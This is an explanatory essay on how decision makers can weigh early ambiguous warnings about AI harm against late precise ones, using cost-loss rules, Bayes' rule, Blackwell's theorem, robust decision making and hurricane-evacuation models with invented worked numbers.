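# Early ambiguous warning versus late precise warning about AI: what each is worth to a decision maker

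## What makes a warning worth having?

A warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is a signal, such as a forecast, a test result or an accident report, that serious harm from AI systems is more likely than previously thought. An early ambiguous warning comes long before the possible harm but is often wrong about whether it will happen, while a late precise warning is usually right but comes shortly before. AI companies, governments and the parties to international agreements have to decide which to act on, and by the time the evidence is good there may be little time left to use it. Weather forecasters, flood engineers and economists worked on versions of this problem long before AI developers did, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

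### A warning has to change a decision

The meteorologist Allan Murphy wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and that they gain value by changing their users' decisions. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) starts from that line and argues that one of the main scores the European weather centre ECMWF already uses for its forecasts measures how much they help people decide. Stanford's *Value-of-Information* defines the value of information more generally as the increase in expected utility from deciding with it instead of without it, so information is worth nothing to someone who will do the same thing either way.

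Accuracy is a poor guide to a warning's value. The Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR) gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always right and which almost nobody needs. A computer model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots does badly on the usual scores, yet it may still be very useful to the person who has to issue the public warning.

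The same forecast can also be useful to one user and worthless to another. Palmer and Richardson looked at forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014, made four and six days ahead. A single yes-or-no forecast was no better than long-run averages for users whose protection was very cheap or very expensive compared with the loss. They did better to protect always or never, respectively. An ensemble forecast, which runs the model many times to produce a probability, helped a much wider range of users.

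### Lead time and response time

Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. *Severe weather warnings for flash floods*, from the US weather agency NOAA, defines it as the number of minutes between a warning being issued and a flood starting in the area the warning covers. The national average includes floods that came with no warning, so the agency can't improve its figure by warning only of floods that are easy to predict.

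Response time is how long a protective measure takes to work, which depends on the measure and not on the warning. Two hours is enough to move a car uphill but not to raise a levee, so a lead time is useful for the measures that fit within it. The US Army Corps of Engineers bases its flood planning on this idea, with residents' warning time determining how much they can do to reduce the damage. The Corps also notes that forecasters can give timely warning by announcing today that a small stream will flood tomorrow, but that the forecast is unlikely to be very accurate.

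Effectiveness (e) is the fraction of the loss that a response averts, and it falls as the response starts later. It is hard to measure even for floods. According to *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning*, empirical studies of how much money flood warnings save are rare, and the saving may depend on the lead time, the severity of the flood and whether people can carry out emergency measures. One analysis of the European flood-warning system estimated that each euro spent returns between 4 and 409 euros, with most of the uncertainty coming from the estimate of avoided losses. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, so any value of e is a guess.

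### Two numbers for false alarms

The hit rate (h) is the chance that the alarm sounds if the threat is real. The false-alarm rate (f) is the chance that the alarm sounds if there is no threat. The false-alarm share is the fraction of all alarms that are false. People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the false-alarm share, and the difference matters for nearly everything that follows.

CAWCR's made-up year of rain forecasts shows how far apart the false-alarm rate and the false-alarm share can be. Forecasters predict rain on 120 days, and it rains on 82 of them. They miss another 23 rainy days and correctly predict no rain on the other 222 days. The hit rate is 82 out of 105 rainy days, or 0.78. The 38 false alarms are 0.15 of the 260 dry days, which is the false-alarm rate, and 0.32 of the 120 rain forecasts, which is the false-alarm share.

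If these forecasters worked in a place with only ten rainy days a year, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, they would catch about 8 of the ten and raise about 52 false alarms on the 355 dry days, so 87% of their alarms would be false. The share of alarms that are false depends on how common the threat is as well as on the quality of the signal, so warnings about rare disasters will mostly be false unless the false-alarm rate is tiny.

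Meteorologists call the share of warnings that prove false the "false alarm ratio". *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) found that 10 of the 26 articles that used the terms in American Meteorological Society journals between 2001 and 2007 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. It also corrects the same mistake in an earlier paper by the same researchers, *False alarms and close calls*, which gives a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for US tornado warnings in 2003. That figure is the share of warnings that were false, so about one warning in four came true. A reader who took it for f would think that the weather service issues a tornado warning on about three out of four calm occasions.

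### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters have a simple rule for when to protect against a bad event. In Palmer and Richardson's version, a user can pay a cost C beforehand to avoid a loss L. If the event has probability p, the expected loss from doing nothing is p × L, so the user should pay when C is less than p × L, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, the user should protect whenever the probability is above 10%. When the probability is just above 10%, protection will turn out to be unnecessary almost nine times out of ten, but it is still the right decision.

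Palmer and Richardson assume that protection averts the whole loss. Where it averts only part, L has to become the loss that protection actually averts, e × L, and the rule is to protect when

C < p × e × L.

Regnier and Harr, in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, start from the same rule for hurricanes but add that preparation costs more as the storm gets closer and that the decision maker can wait for the next forecast before choosing. A late warning can be worth less because C is higher, as in their model, or because e is lower. The worked example below keeps C fixed and lets e fall.

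The rule needs a number for L even when the loss includes human suffering, as Palmer and Richardson acknowledge. It treats a gamble as no worse than its average outcome, so a government facing a loss it could not recover from might reasonably protect at a lower probability than C/L. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting, which can be very valuable.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and anyone who wants to use the method should put in their own. A decision maker thinks that there is a 10% chance that some AI threat is real, so the prior, the probability before any signal, is p = 0.1. If the threat is real and nobody responds, the loss is 100. A full response costs 12. There are two possible signals:

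- The early signal has a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3. It leaves time to avert 90% of the loss.
- The late signal has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. It leaves time to avert 20% of the loss.

Without a signal, the decision maker does not respond, because an early response would avert 0.1 × 90 = 9 on average, which is less than 12, and a late one would avert only 2.

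Bayes' rule gives the probability of the threat once an alarm has sounded, called the posterior:

posterior = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

The probability that an alarm is true is the chance of a true alarm divided by the chance of any alarm. For the early signal this is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%. For the late signal it is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.018), or about 84%. Among 1,000 decision makers in this position, 100 would face a real threat.

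| Out of 1,000 cases | Early signal | Late signal |
|---|---|---|
| Threat real, alarm sounds | 70 | 95 |
| Threat real, no alarm | 30 | 5 |
| No threat, alarm sounds | 270 | 18 |
| No threat, no alarm | 630 | 882 |
| Probability of threat after an alarm | 21% | 84% |
| False-alarm share | 79% | 16% |
| Probability of threat after silence | 4.5% | 0.6% |

We can also do the calculation with odds. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and an alarm multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. This ratio is about 2.3 for the early signal and 47.5 for the late one. An early alarm is weak evidence, and the ratio measures the strength of that evidence regardless of how common the threat is.

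A warning can be worth having even if 79% of its alarms are false, as the early signal's are, because it can change a decision. The early signal is right in 700 cases out of 1,000, while a siren that never sounded would be right in 900 but would never change anyone's decision. After the early alarm, an immediate response averts an expected loss of 0.206 × 90, or about 18.5, at a cost of 12. The late alarm also justifies a response, though by less, since 0.841 × 20 is about 16.8. The decision maker needs a probability of only 13% to act when 90% of the loss is still avoidable, but 60% when 20% is avoidable. Each signal can therefore be worth having, and how much each is worth also depends on how often its alarm sounds.

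### Noise and ambiguity

The calculations above require the decision maker to know h and f. A signal that is often wrong, but at a known rate, is noisy; if its error rates are unknown, it is ambiguous in a stricter sense. *Ambiguity, Information Quality and Asset Pricing* (Epstein and Schneider, 2004) gives an example of the difference.

Somebody flips a fair coin and puts a black ball in an urn for heads or a white ball for tails. The urn also holds other balls, half black and half white. You draw one ball and it is black. If there are four other balls, the probability that the coin ball is black is 3/5. If there are either two or six others and you have no idea which, the probability is somewhere between 4/7 (about 57%) and 2/3. The draw is a noisy signal in the first case and an ambiguous one in the second. Epstein and Schneider conclude that the quality of information has two dimensions,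 how precise the signal is and how wide the range of precisions it might have is.

They expect most people to prefer betting on the urn with four others, whether they bet that the coin ball is black or white. No single belief about the other urn fits both choices. Preferring the known urn for a bet on black implies a probability below 0.3 that the other urn holds two others, while preferring it for a bet on white implies a probability above 0.3. (The 2004 draft reverses these inequalities, but the contradiction is the same.) Epstein and Halevy (2019), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, tested a related problem in a Toronto laboratory. Subjects who got ambiguous signals departed significantly further from Bayes' rule than those who got signals of known accuracy. Because the subjects were betting on urns, the result is only suggestive about ministries and company boards.

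Ambiguity alone is no reason to do nothing. A strict Bayesian would handle unknown error rates by putting weights on the possible values and taking the average, and sometimes that works. Suppose the early signal's hit rate is still 0.7, but its false-alarm rate could be 0.1 or 0.6. An alarm then means a 44% or an 11% chance of the threat, and the bar for acting is 13%. With equal weights, the average false-alarm rate is 0.35 and the chance of the threat is 18%, so the decision maker should respond. Holding off would be justified only if more than about four-fifths of the weight were on 0.6. But two reasonable people can choose different weights, and no record exists to settle which of them is right.

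In Epstein and Schneider's own model, the decision maker drops the weights and judges each option by its worst case. Here that favours responding, because the worst-case expected loss is 44 from doing nothing and about 16 from responding, including the tenth of the loss that responding doesn't prevent. But someone who considered only the worst case for the net gain from responding would see a possible loss of about 2 and hold off. Under ambiguity, people who agree on every number can still choose differently if they use different decision rules.

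Early warnings about AI are mostly ambiguous in this strict sense as well as noisy. CAWCR's rain table works because a year supplies 365 forecasts and their outcomes. Nobody can fill in such a table for warnings about disasters that have not happened and systems that change from year to year. The f of 0.3 in the worked example stands in for a number no one has measured. Error rates are easier to measure for late warnings because testers can often repeat a test on the system in question and count the errors, although the error rate may be different outside the laboratory.

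Two hypothetical cases show the contrast between an early, ambiguous warning and a late, precise one. In the first, a researcher plots the scores of successive AI models on biology questions and argues that within about four years a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. The scores are accurate, but nobody knows how often rising scores lead to practical help in a laboratory. Four years is enough time to introduce screening of synthetic DNA orders. In the second, testers give a finished model a copy of a company's network five weeks before the model's release, and it breaks in without human help in 18 of 20 runs. Few people would dispute what that model can do. The developer can still delay the release or restrict access, but five weeks is not enough time for hospitals and power companies to repair their networks before someone else builds a similar model.

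## When is a vague early warning worth more than a precise late one?

If two warnings arrive at the same time, the more precise one is usually better. David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) states this idea exactly. His theorem helps isolate the advantage of an early ambiguous warning, which in the worked example is only that it comes sooner.

### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell compared signals by asking whether one is a garbled version of the other. Garbling a signal means adding random noise to it without any further information about whether the threat is real. Suppose an unreliable clerk relays the late signal from the worked example, with its hit rate of 0.95 and false-alarm rate of 0.02, to a minister. The clerk passes on 72% of alarms and reports an alarm 29% of the time when there is none. The minister then hears an alarm in 70% of the cases where the threat is real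 and in 30% of the cases where it isn't, which match the early signal's hit and false-alarm rates. The minister therefore learns no more from the early signal than from a garbled version of the late one.

According to the theorem, one signal is worth at least as much as another to every decision maker, with any prior and any stakes, if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. The "if" direction holds because a minister who hears the late signal directly could always hire the clerk, and so can do at least as well as a minister who gets only the clerk's reports. For the harder converse, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that if no garbling turns the first signal into the second, the second does strictly better for some prior and some decision.

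QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that a more informative signal also moves beliefs further from the prior. In the worked example, the late signal shifts the decision maker's estimate more than the early one does, whether the result is an alarm or silence.

Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked this way. When a threat is either real or not, the comparison depends only on the rates of missed threats and false alarms, as Blackwell showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), and a signal can be better on one and worse on the other. For example, a strict alarm might catch 50% of real threats with a 2% false-alarm rate, while a sensitive alarm catches 95% with a 30% false-alarm rate. Neither is a garbling of the other. If both leave time to avert 90% of the loss in the worked example, the sensitive alarm is worth more when a response costs 12, and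 the strict alarm is worth more when it costs 20.

Late tests of AI models could easily be strict alarms, because they miss any danger that the testers did not think of. An early warning may then cover more dangers as well as leave more time to act. The worked example excludes this possibility by assuming that the late signal has lower rates of both false alarms and missed dangers.

### The value of acting on an alarm

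Blackwell's theorem assumes that the decision maker has the same options whichever signal they receive. That assumption fails when one signal arrives later, because a response that starts later prevents less of the loss. To compare an early signal with a late one, we have to value each together with the response it still leaves time for.

A true alarm sounds with probability p × h, and responding to it averts e × L. Any alarm, true or false, sounds with probability p × h + (1 − p) × f, and responding to it costs C. The expected net value of a policy of acting on the alarm is therefore

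p × h × e × L − [p × h + (1 − p) × f] × C.

The early signal is worth 0.07 × 90 − 0.34 × 12 = 6.30 − 4.08 = 2.22. The late signal is worth 0.095 × 20 − 0.113 × 12 = 1.90 − 1.36 = 0.54. The early signal is therefore worth about four times as much.

If the formula gives a negative result, the decision maker should ignore the alarm and get zero, so a signal is never worth less than zero to someone who can ignore it. Its value can be negative for a minister who has to respond to every alarm for political reasons. The formula measures the gain over doing nothing, which is the right comparison here because the decision maker would not respond without a signal. It counts the wasted response to a false alarm but not any loss of trust.

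We can use the formula to separate the value lost by being late from the value lost by being vague. If the late signal arrived as soon as the early one, it would be worth 7.19. Its lateness reduces that value by 6.65, while the early signal's poor error rates make it worth 4.97 less than 7.19. If the early signal arrived late, it would be worth nothing, since acting on it would avert 1.40 on average at a cost of 4.08.

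The result depends heavily on how much of the loss a late response can still avert. Each extra percentage point averted adds 0.095 to the value of the late signal, and the two signals are worth the same when the late response averts about 38%. Above that, the late signal is worth more. Under these numbers, the late, precise signal is therefore better if the harm from an AI system builds up slowly enough that a rushed response still prevents half of it.

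The comparison also assumes that the decision maker gets only one of the two warnings. Someone who expects both can wait for the precise one, an option the next section discusses.

### How sharp a signal has to be

The formula also gives the least informative alarm that is worth acting on. If the threat is real, a response gains e × L − C, and if it is not, a response loses C. Acting pays when the odds of the threat after the alarm are greater than C / (e × L − C). Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the condition is

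h / f > [(1 − p) / p] × [C / (e × L − C)].

With a prior of 10%, the first bracket is 9. When 90% of the loss is still avoidable, the second is 12/78, and an alarm needs a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 to justify a response. When 20% is avoidable, the second bracket is 12/8 and the required ratio is 13.5. The early signal's ratio of 2.3 is enough to justify an early response but would be far too weak to justify a late one.

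The required ratio rises slowly at first and then very fast as the response becomes less effective. It is 2.25 when the response averts 60% of the loss, 3.9 at 40% and 36 at 15%. At 12% the response averts only as much as it costs, so even certainty that the threat is real can't justify it. Someone who keeps asking for better evidence while the response becomes less effective can end up with proof of the threat only after responding has stopped being worthwhile.

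A signal can pass the test and still be worth little. An early signal that caught only one real threat in 20, with a false-alarm rate of 0.001, would have a likelihood ratio of 50, slightly better than that of the late signal. But acting on it would be worth only 0.38. The vague early signal is worth nearly six times as much because it catches 14 times as many threats.

### Changing one number at a time

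The table shows how each signal's net value changes when one of the invented inputs varies and the others stay the same.

| Change to the example | Early signal | Late signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 0.54 |
| A response costs 6 | 4.26 | 1.22 |
| A response costs 18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| The prior is 5% | 0 | 0.15 |
| The prior is 20% | 8.04 | 1.33 |
| The loss is 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The loss is 200 | 8.52 | 2.44 |
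| An early response averts 60% | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| A late response averts 40% | 2.22 | 2.44 |

The late signal is worth more in three of the rows, and in two of those the gap between early and late effectiveness has narrowed. The early signal remains worth more only if an early response averts at least 66% of the loss. That condition is demanding for AI because people may not yet know which protective measures work, and years of lead time are worth little without a useful response.

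When the prior probability of a threat is only 5%, the early signal produces so many false alarms that acting on it loses money, while the late signal is still worth a little. The early signal is worth more than the late one only when the prior is above about 6.7%. Below about 3.1%, neither signal is worth acting on.

A vague warning can change a decision only when the decision was fairly close without it. At a prior as high as 20%, responding immediately with no warning is already worth 6, so the early signal adds about 2. Above about 26%, the decision maker should respond early even if the early alarm does not go off, so the signal has no value as information.

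Apart from scaling the result, cost and loss matter only through their ratio. In this example, changing either one alone cannot make the late signal worth more than the early one, because as the response gets more expensive, the late signal's value reaches zero before the early signal's does. If a late response averted 30% of the loss instead of 20%, the late signal would be worth more whenever a response cost more than about 15, because it leads to so few wasted responses.

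The early warning is therefore worth more when acting early would prevent most of the loss and acting late would prevent little of it, when the threat is neither very unlikely nor so likely that one should act anyway, and when the burden of responding is small compared with the loss. The late warning is worth more if a late response still works well enough or if the threat is rare. A large burden also favors the late warning, provided that responding late would still do enough good.

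### The objection that nobody knows the probabilities

All this takes p, h and f as given, but nobody has measured them for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using such numbers, specifically estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction.

They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable model. This is possible for asteroid impacts, because the physics is well understood and thousands of small impacts show how often to expect large ones, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and governance. The third is to rely on the forecaster's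 own judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot settle who is right, because ordinary scoring barely penalises people who overestimate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Telling the two apart would take something like a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule, and far more with another.

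They also worry about multiplying a made-up probability by an enormous loss. In the worked example, raising the loss from 100 to 10,000 lowers the probability needed to justify an early response from 13% to 0.13%. Even someone who started from the lowest of the three figures, 0.38%, should then respond immediately, whether or not an alarm ever sounds. The size of the loss has settled the decision, so there is no longer any reason to look for warnings.

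The argument is strongest against estimates of extinction risk. It is not an objection to forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, or to companies using risk forecasts privately. But the gap in evidence behind the argument also affects estimates of smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

### Break-even analysis

One reply is to use break-even analysis, which finds what the numbers would have to be to change the decision. Given the other inputs, acting on the early alarm is worthwhile if the prior probability of the threat is above about 6.2%. Two officials who put that probability at 8% and 25% disagree by a factor of three, but both should act when the alarm sounds.

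The same approach works for the error rates. Acting on the early signal is worthwhile if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.51, and better than waiting for the late signal if the rate is below about 0.46. The decision maker therefore only has to defend the claim that the alarm would stay silent more than about half the time if there were no threat, not the exact figure of 0.3. People can argue about that claim more sensibly than about whether the rate is 0.25 or 0.35.

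Break-even analysis is least helpful when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, as the tournament's do. If we use those estimates as priors and keep the other invented numbers, an early alarm needs a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 to justify a response at 12%, about 5 at 3%, and about 40 at 0.38%. The early signal's ratio is 2.3, so it justifies a response only at 12%. The tournament's estimates are for extinction, a far worse loss than the example assumes, which would lower all three thresholds. Still, break-even analysis can only show people what they disagree about, which here is whether the prior is nearer 12% or 3%.

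Testing one number at a time can also make a conclusion look safer than it is. The early signal would be worth 1.14 if its false-alarm rate were 0.4 instead of 0.3, and 1.17 if an early response averted 75% of the loss instead of 90%. Both values are above the late signal's 0.54. If both changes applied, the early signal would be worth 0.09, less than the late signal. The two errors are quite likely to occur together, since an advocate of early action may be optimistic about the warning and the response for the same reasons.

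### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making to handle many uncertain numbers at once. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes its aim as making better decisions without trying to make better predictions. The analyst tests the available strategies against a large number of possible futures and looks for one that does tolerably well in most of them.

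*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes a study of climate policy in which Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a mixture of the two across 1,611 combinations of uncertain assumptions. For each strategy in each future, they calculated the regret, which is how much worse the strategy does than the best one available in that future. The next step in the method is to search the wider range of assumptions for cases that would overturn the result.

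We can do a very small version of this analysis with the worked example. Suppose the prior is either 3% or 20%, and a late response averts either 20% or 50% of the loss, which makes four possible futures. The decision maker must choose in advance whether to do nothing, respond immediately, act on the early alarm or act on the late alarm. The table gives the regret of each policy.

| Future | Do nothing | Respond immediately | Act on early alarm | Act on late alarm |
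|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 3%, late response averts 20% | 0.0 | 9.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Prior 3%, late response averts 50% | 0.9 | 10.2 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Prior 20%, late response averts 20% | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Prior 20%, late response averts 50% | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Acting on the early alarm has a worst-case regret of 2.7, compared with 6.7 for acting on the late alarm, 8.0 for doing nothing and 10.2 for responding immediately. This is a reason to heed the vague warning that doesn't require choosing between 3% and 20%. An analyst would normally then look for a new option with less regret everywhere, such as a cheaper partial response.

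But which warning is preferred depends on how much regret counts as tolerable. Lempert and his colleagues define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, and Mogensen and Thorstad could find no account of how small that regret must be. If a regret of up to 3 is acceptable, acting on the early alarm is tolerable in all four futures and acting on the late alarm in three. If the limit is 1.5, acting on the early alarm is tolerable in only two, and acting on the late alarm is still tolerable in three.

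Mogensen and Thorstad also suspect that the method implicitly reintroduces probabilities. Counting the futures in which a policy does well treats each of them as equally likely, or at least as equally important. Someone had to choose to include 3% and 20% in the table and leave out 0.1%. Mogensen and Thorstad also question why a decision maker should settle for a policy that is good enough instead of choosing the most robust one. If the most robust policy is the one with the smallest worst regret, that policy is to act on the early alarm, whatever the limit.

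Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to this approach. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they ask policymakers to prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, and they list early warning systems among these measures. The disagreement is about costly measures. In their essay on extinction estimates, they call for policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A full response in the worked example can't meet that standard, because it costs 12 and averts nothing when the threat is not real. A reader who commented on the essay asked whether policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. Doing nothing fails that test, with a regret of 8.0 in both futures with a 20% prior.

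Neither method determines who should bear the cost. The formula has a single C, but restricting the release of an AI model puts the cost on its developer and on ordinary users to stop a few criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than others, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists. Somebody could accept every number in the tables and still think that a government has no right to act on a 21% chance. A higher value of C might represent part of this objection, but the objector could reasonably reply that it can't be measured as a cost.

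Both methods also need a named threat. A warning that "something will go wrong" has no L and no hit rate, so a decision maker can't calculate a break-even point for it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the list of possible disasters from the most advanced AI systems is incomplete, which is a deeper problem than not knowing the probability of each. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios of AI disasters and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each one.

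American insurers already estimate what they would lose in an invented terrorist attack, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. An underwriter's estimate for an invented AI disaster would still be a judgement, but it would be about a specific event, and other people could check each step of the reasoning.

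## When does it pay to wait for better evidence?

The comparisons so far give the decision maker one warning and one chance to use it. Someone who hears an early alarm can usually act on it, ignore it, or wait for the late signal and decide then. Hurricane researchers have worked out how to weigh the better evidence gained by waiting against the weaker response that results from the delay.

### Act, ignore or wait

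Kim and Bickel, in *Roads or Radar*, model an official who has to decide whether to evacuate a stretch of coast as a storm approaches. A new forecast arrives at each stage until stage N, when the storm either hits or misses. At stage j the official picks whichever of three options has the lowest expected expense:

V(j) = min { s × L(N), C(j) + s × L(j), γ + E[V(j+1)] }.

V(j) is the total expense the official should expect from stage j onwards if they make the best choice at every stage, and s is the current estimated probability of a strike.

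- The first term is the expense of ignoring the storm. L(N) is the loss if nobody leaves, and the official suffers it with probability s.
- The second term is the expense of evacuating now. The official pays C(j) for certain and still risks L(j), the loss that remains when the evacuation starts at stage j. L(j) grows with delay.
- The third term is the expense of waiting. Watching the storm for one more stage costs a small amount, γ, and E[V(j+1)] is the expected expense at the next stage, averaged over all the forecasts that might arrive.

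In the full model the losses also depend on how strong the storm is likely to be.

Because V appears on both sides of the equation, the official has to solve the problem backwards, a method called dynamic programming. At the last decision point no more useful forecasts will come, so waiting is the same as ignoring the storm, and the official only has to compare that with a very late evacuation. Once the official knows those expenses for every possible value of s, they can work out the stage before, and so on back to the first.

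Kim and Bickel work through an example in a simpler 2007 version of the paper. Evacuating costs 1, a strike on an unprotected coast costs 5, and there are 30 stages. Evacuating at stage 0 averts the whole loss, and the share averted falls steadily to zero at stage 30. The probability of a strike starts at about 17%, so ignoring the storm costs 0.83 on average, while evacuating immediately costs 1 and waiting, then choosing well, costs 0.49. If the next forecast is for a hit, the probability rises to 55% and the official should evacuate immediately.

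If no more forecasts are coming, the probability of a strike needed to justify evacuating is C / (L(N) − L(j)). This is the cost-loss rule with L(N) − L(j) in place of e × L. The required probability rises from 21% at stage 1 to 86% at stage 23, and after stage 24 an evacuation costs more than it could save. At stage 29, an official who is 83% sure of a strike should do nothing, because an evacuation would cost 1 and save about 0.14.

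At each early stage, the official should evacuate above an upper probability threshold, ignore the storm below a lower one and wait in between. The thresholds move closer together as forecasts accumulate, and after stage 12 waiting is never the best choice in this example. The best action at a given probability can also change over time. In one case from the later, ten-stage version, the official faces a 15% chance of a hurricane of the highest category. The best choice is to evacuate at any of the first six stages, wait at the next three and ignore the storm at the last.

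### Subtracting the value of waiting

Regnier and Harr turn the same idea into a rule that is easier to remember. They add one term to the cost-loss rule, so that the decision maker should prepare when

C < p × L − (value of waiting).

The rule sets a higher bar for acting now if better forecasts will arrive in time to be used. If no better evidence is coming, waiting has no value and the ordinary rule applies.

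Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, compare the two rules using a model of storm movement based on historical hurricane tracks. Anticipating future forecasts saves decision makers in Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, up to 8% of expected costs. Lederer (2008), reviewing the model in *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability*, reports that the savings are largest for preparations that need between 24 and 60 hours, when a delay of six or twelve hours often brings valuable information. In 10,000 simulated storms, false alarms fell by about a quarter, but there were slightly more late preparations and more strikes on unprepared targets. For a town that could not recover from a strike, those extra strikes could outweigh the saving.

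How quickly the evidence will improve can matter as much as how strong it is today. In *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, Regnier and Harr imagine two officials who each face a 30% chance of hurricane-force winds in 36 hours. The Miami official should not expect much better forecasts for at least 12 hours, so ordering an evacuation now could be right. The Norfolk official can expect dramatically better forecasts within 6 to 12 hours, so waiting could be right.

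A company that decides to wait after a warning about AI should be able to name the evidence it is waiting for and say roughly when it will arrive, because otherwise waiting is the same as ignoring the warning.

### The worked example after an early alarm

We can apply Regnier and Harr's rule to the worked example, using the same invented numbers. After the early alarm, the chance of the threat is 21%, and acting now is worth 18.5 − 12 = 6.5.

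Suppose instead that the decision maker waits and responds only if the late alarm sounds. We assume that the two signals err independently, so a false early alarm does not make a false late one more likely. There is a 19.6% chance that the threat is real and the late alarm detects it, and a 1.6% chance of a false late alarm. The late response averts 20% of the loss and costs 12, so waiting is worth 0.196 × 20 − 0.211 × 12, or about 1.4. Under Regnier and Harr's rule, the decision maker should act now, because the expected saving of 18.5 less the 1.4 for waiting is 17.1, well above the cost of 12.

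The late alarm would raise the probability of the threat to 92%, and silence would lower it to 1.3%. This is very strong evidence, but it is worth much less than the chance to respond early. The table shows how this result changes as a late response becomes more effective. Its last two columns give the probability below which the decision maker should ignore the threat and the probability above which they should act. Between the two, they should wait.

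| Share of the loss a late response averts | Value of waiting after the early alarm | Ignore if the probability is below | Act now if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 3.1% | 14.3% |
| 35% | 4.3 | 1.1% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 7.2 | 0.7% | 21.9% |
| 65% | 10.2 | 0.5% | 29.8% |

Acting now is worth 6.5 in every row, so waiting is better once a late response averts more than about 46% of the loss. The more of the loss a late response averts, the more likely the threat must be to justify acting now. If a late response averts half the loss, a 21% chance of the threat doesn't justify acting now, though it would if there were no late signal to wait for.

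Assuming that the early and late signals have independent errors raises the estimated value of waiting. Their errors could be correlated if, for example, an early forecast and a late test of an AI model both relied on the same flawed measure of its abilities. If the late signal's false-alarm rate were 10% instead of 2% in cases where the early alarm was false, waiting would be worth only about 0.6.

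### Faster responses or better forecasts

An official with a limited budget can spend it on evacuation routes or on better forecasts. Kim and Bickel compare the two for a weak hurricane with a 15% chance of striking. Halving the time an evacuation takes cuts the expected cost by 20%. Halving the radius of uncertainty around the storm's forecast position cuts it by 7%, and halving the uncertainty in the storm's forecast strength cuts it by 5%.

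Someone who can respond quickly can wait longer for better evidence. In a variant of the 2007 example, the official can keep waiting for forecasts until stage 18 at normal evacuation speed and until stage 22 at double speed. The first increases in speed bring the largest savings.

Kim and Bickel warn that no general result follows from the example, because a 50% change in one parameter may be much harder to achieve than a 50% change in another, and they have no cost estimates for either. The ranking also reverses at the extremes, where perfect knowledge of whether the storm will strike would cut the expense by 70% and instant evacuation would cut it by 47%. Improvements of both kinds have been valuable in practice. Molina and Rudik, in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, estimate that forecast improvements since 2007 have cut the total cost of US hurricanes by 19%. Regnier (2020),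 in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, finds that in some regions each six hours cut from the required lead time can lower the false-alarm rate by more than 10%.

The worked example allows a similar comparison. The table shows what it is worth to have both signals, measured before either has sounded.

| Change to the example | Value of having both signals |
|---|---|
| None | 2.30 |
| The late signal never errs | 2.46 |
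| A late response averts 50% of the loss | 3.39 |
| The early signal's false-alarm rate is 0.15 | 3.88 |

Making the late signal perfect adds only 0.16, because it still arrives too late to do much good. It would add 0.41 if a late response averted half the loss. An AI company that spends heavily on more accurate tests of finished models, but has no faster way to respond to the results, may be in the situation shown in the second row. Improving the early signal adds the most here, but may also be the hardest improvement to make.

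### Recovering part of the cost

The example so far assumes that the decision maker cannot recover any of the cost of 12 after responding, but many responses are partly reversible. A company that postpones a model's release can end the delay if tests find no problem, although it will not recover the lost sales.

Suppose the decision maker can cancel the response if the late signal gives no alarm, and so recover 6, half the cost. After an early alarm, the late signal gives no alarm 79% of the time, so cancelling recovers 4.7 on average. In 1% of cases, though, the threat is real and the late signal misses it, and losing protection in those cases lowers the average value by 0.9. Acting now is then worth 6.5 + 4.7 − 0.9, or about 10.3.

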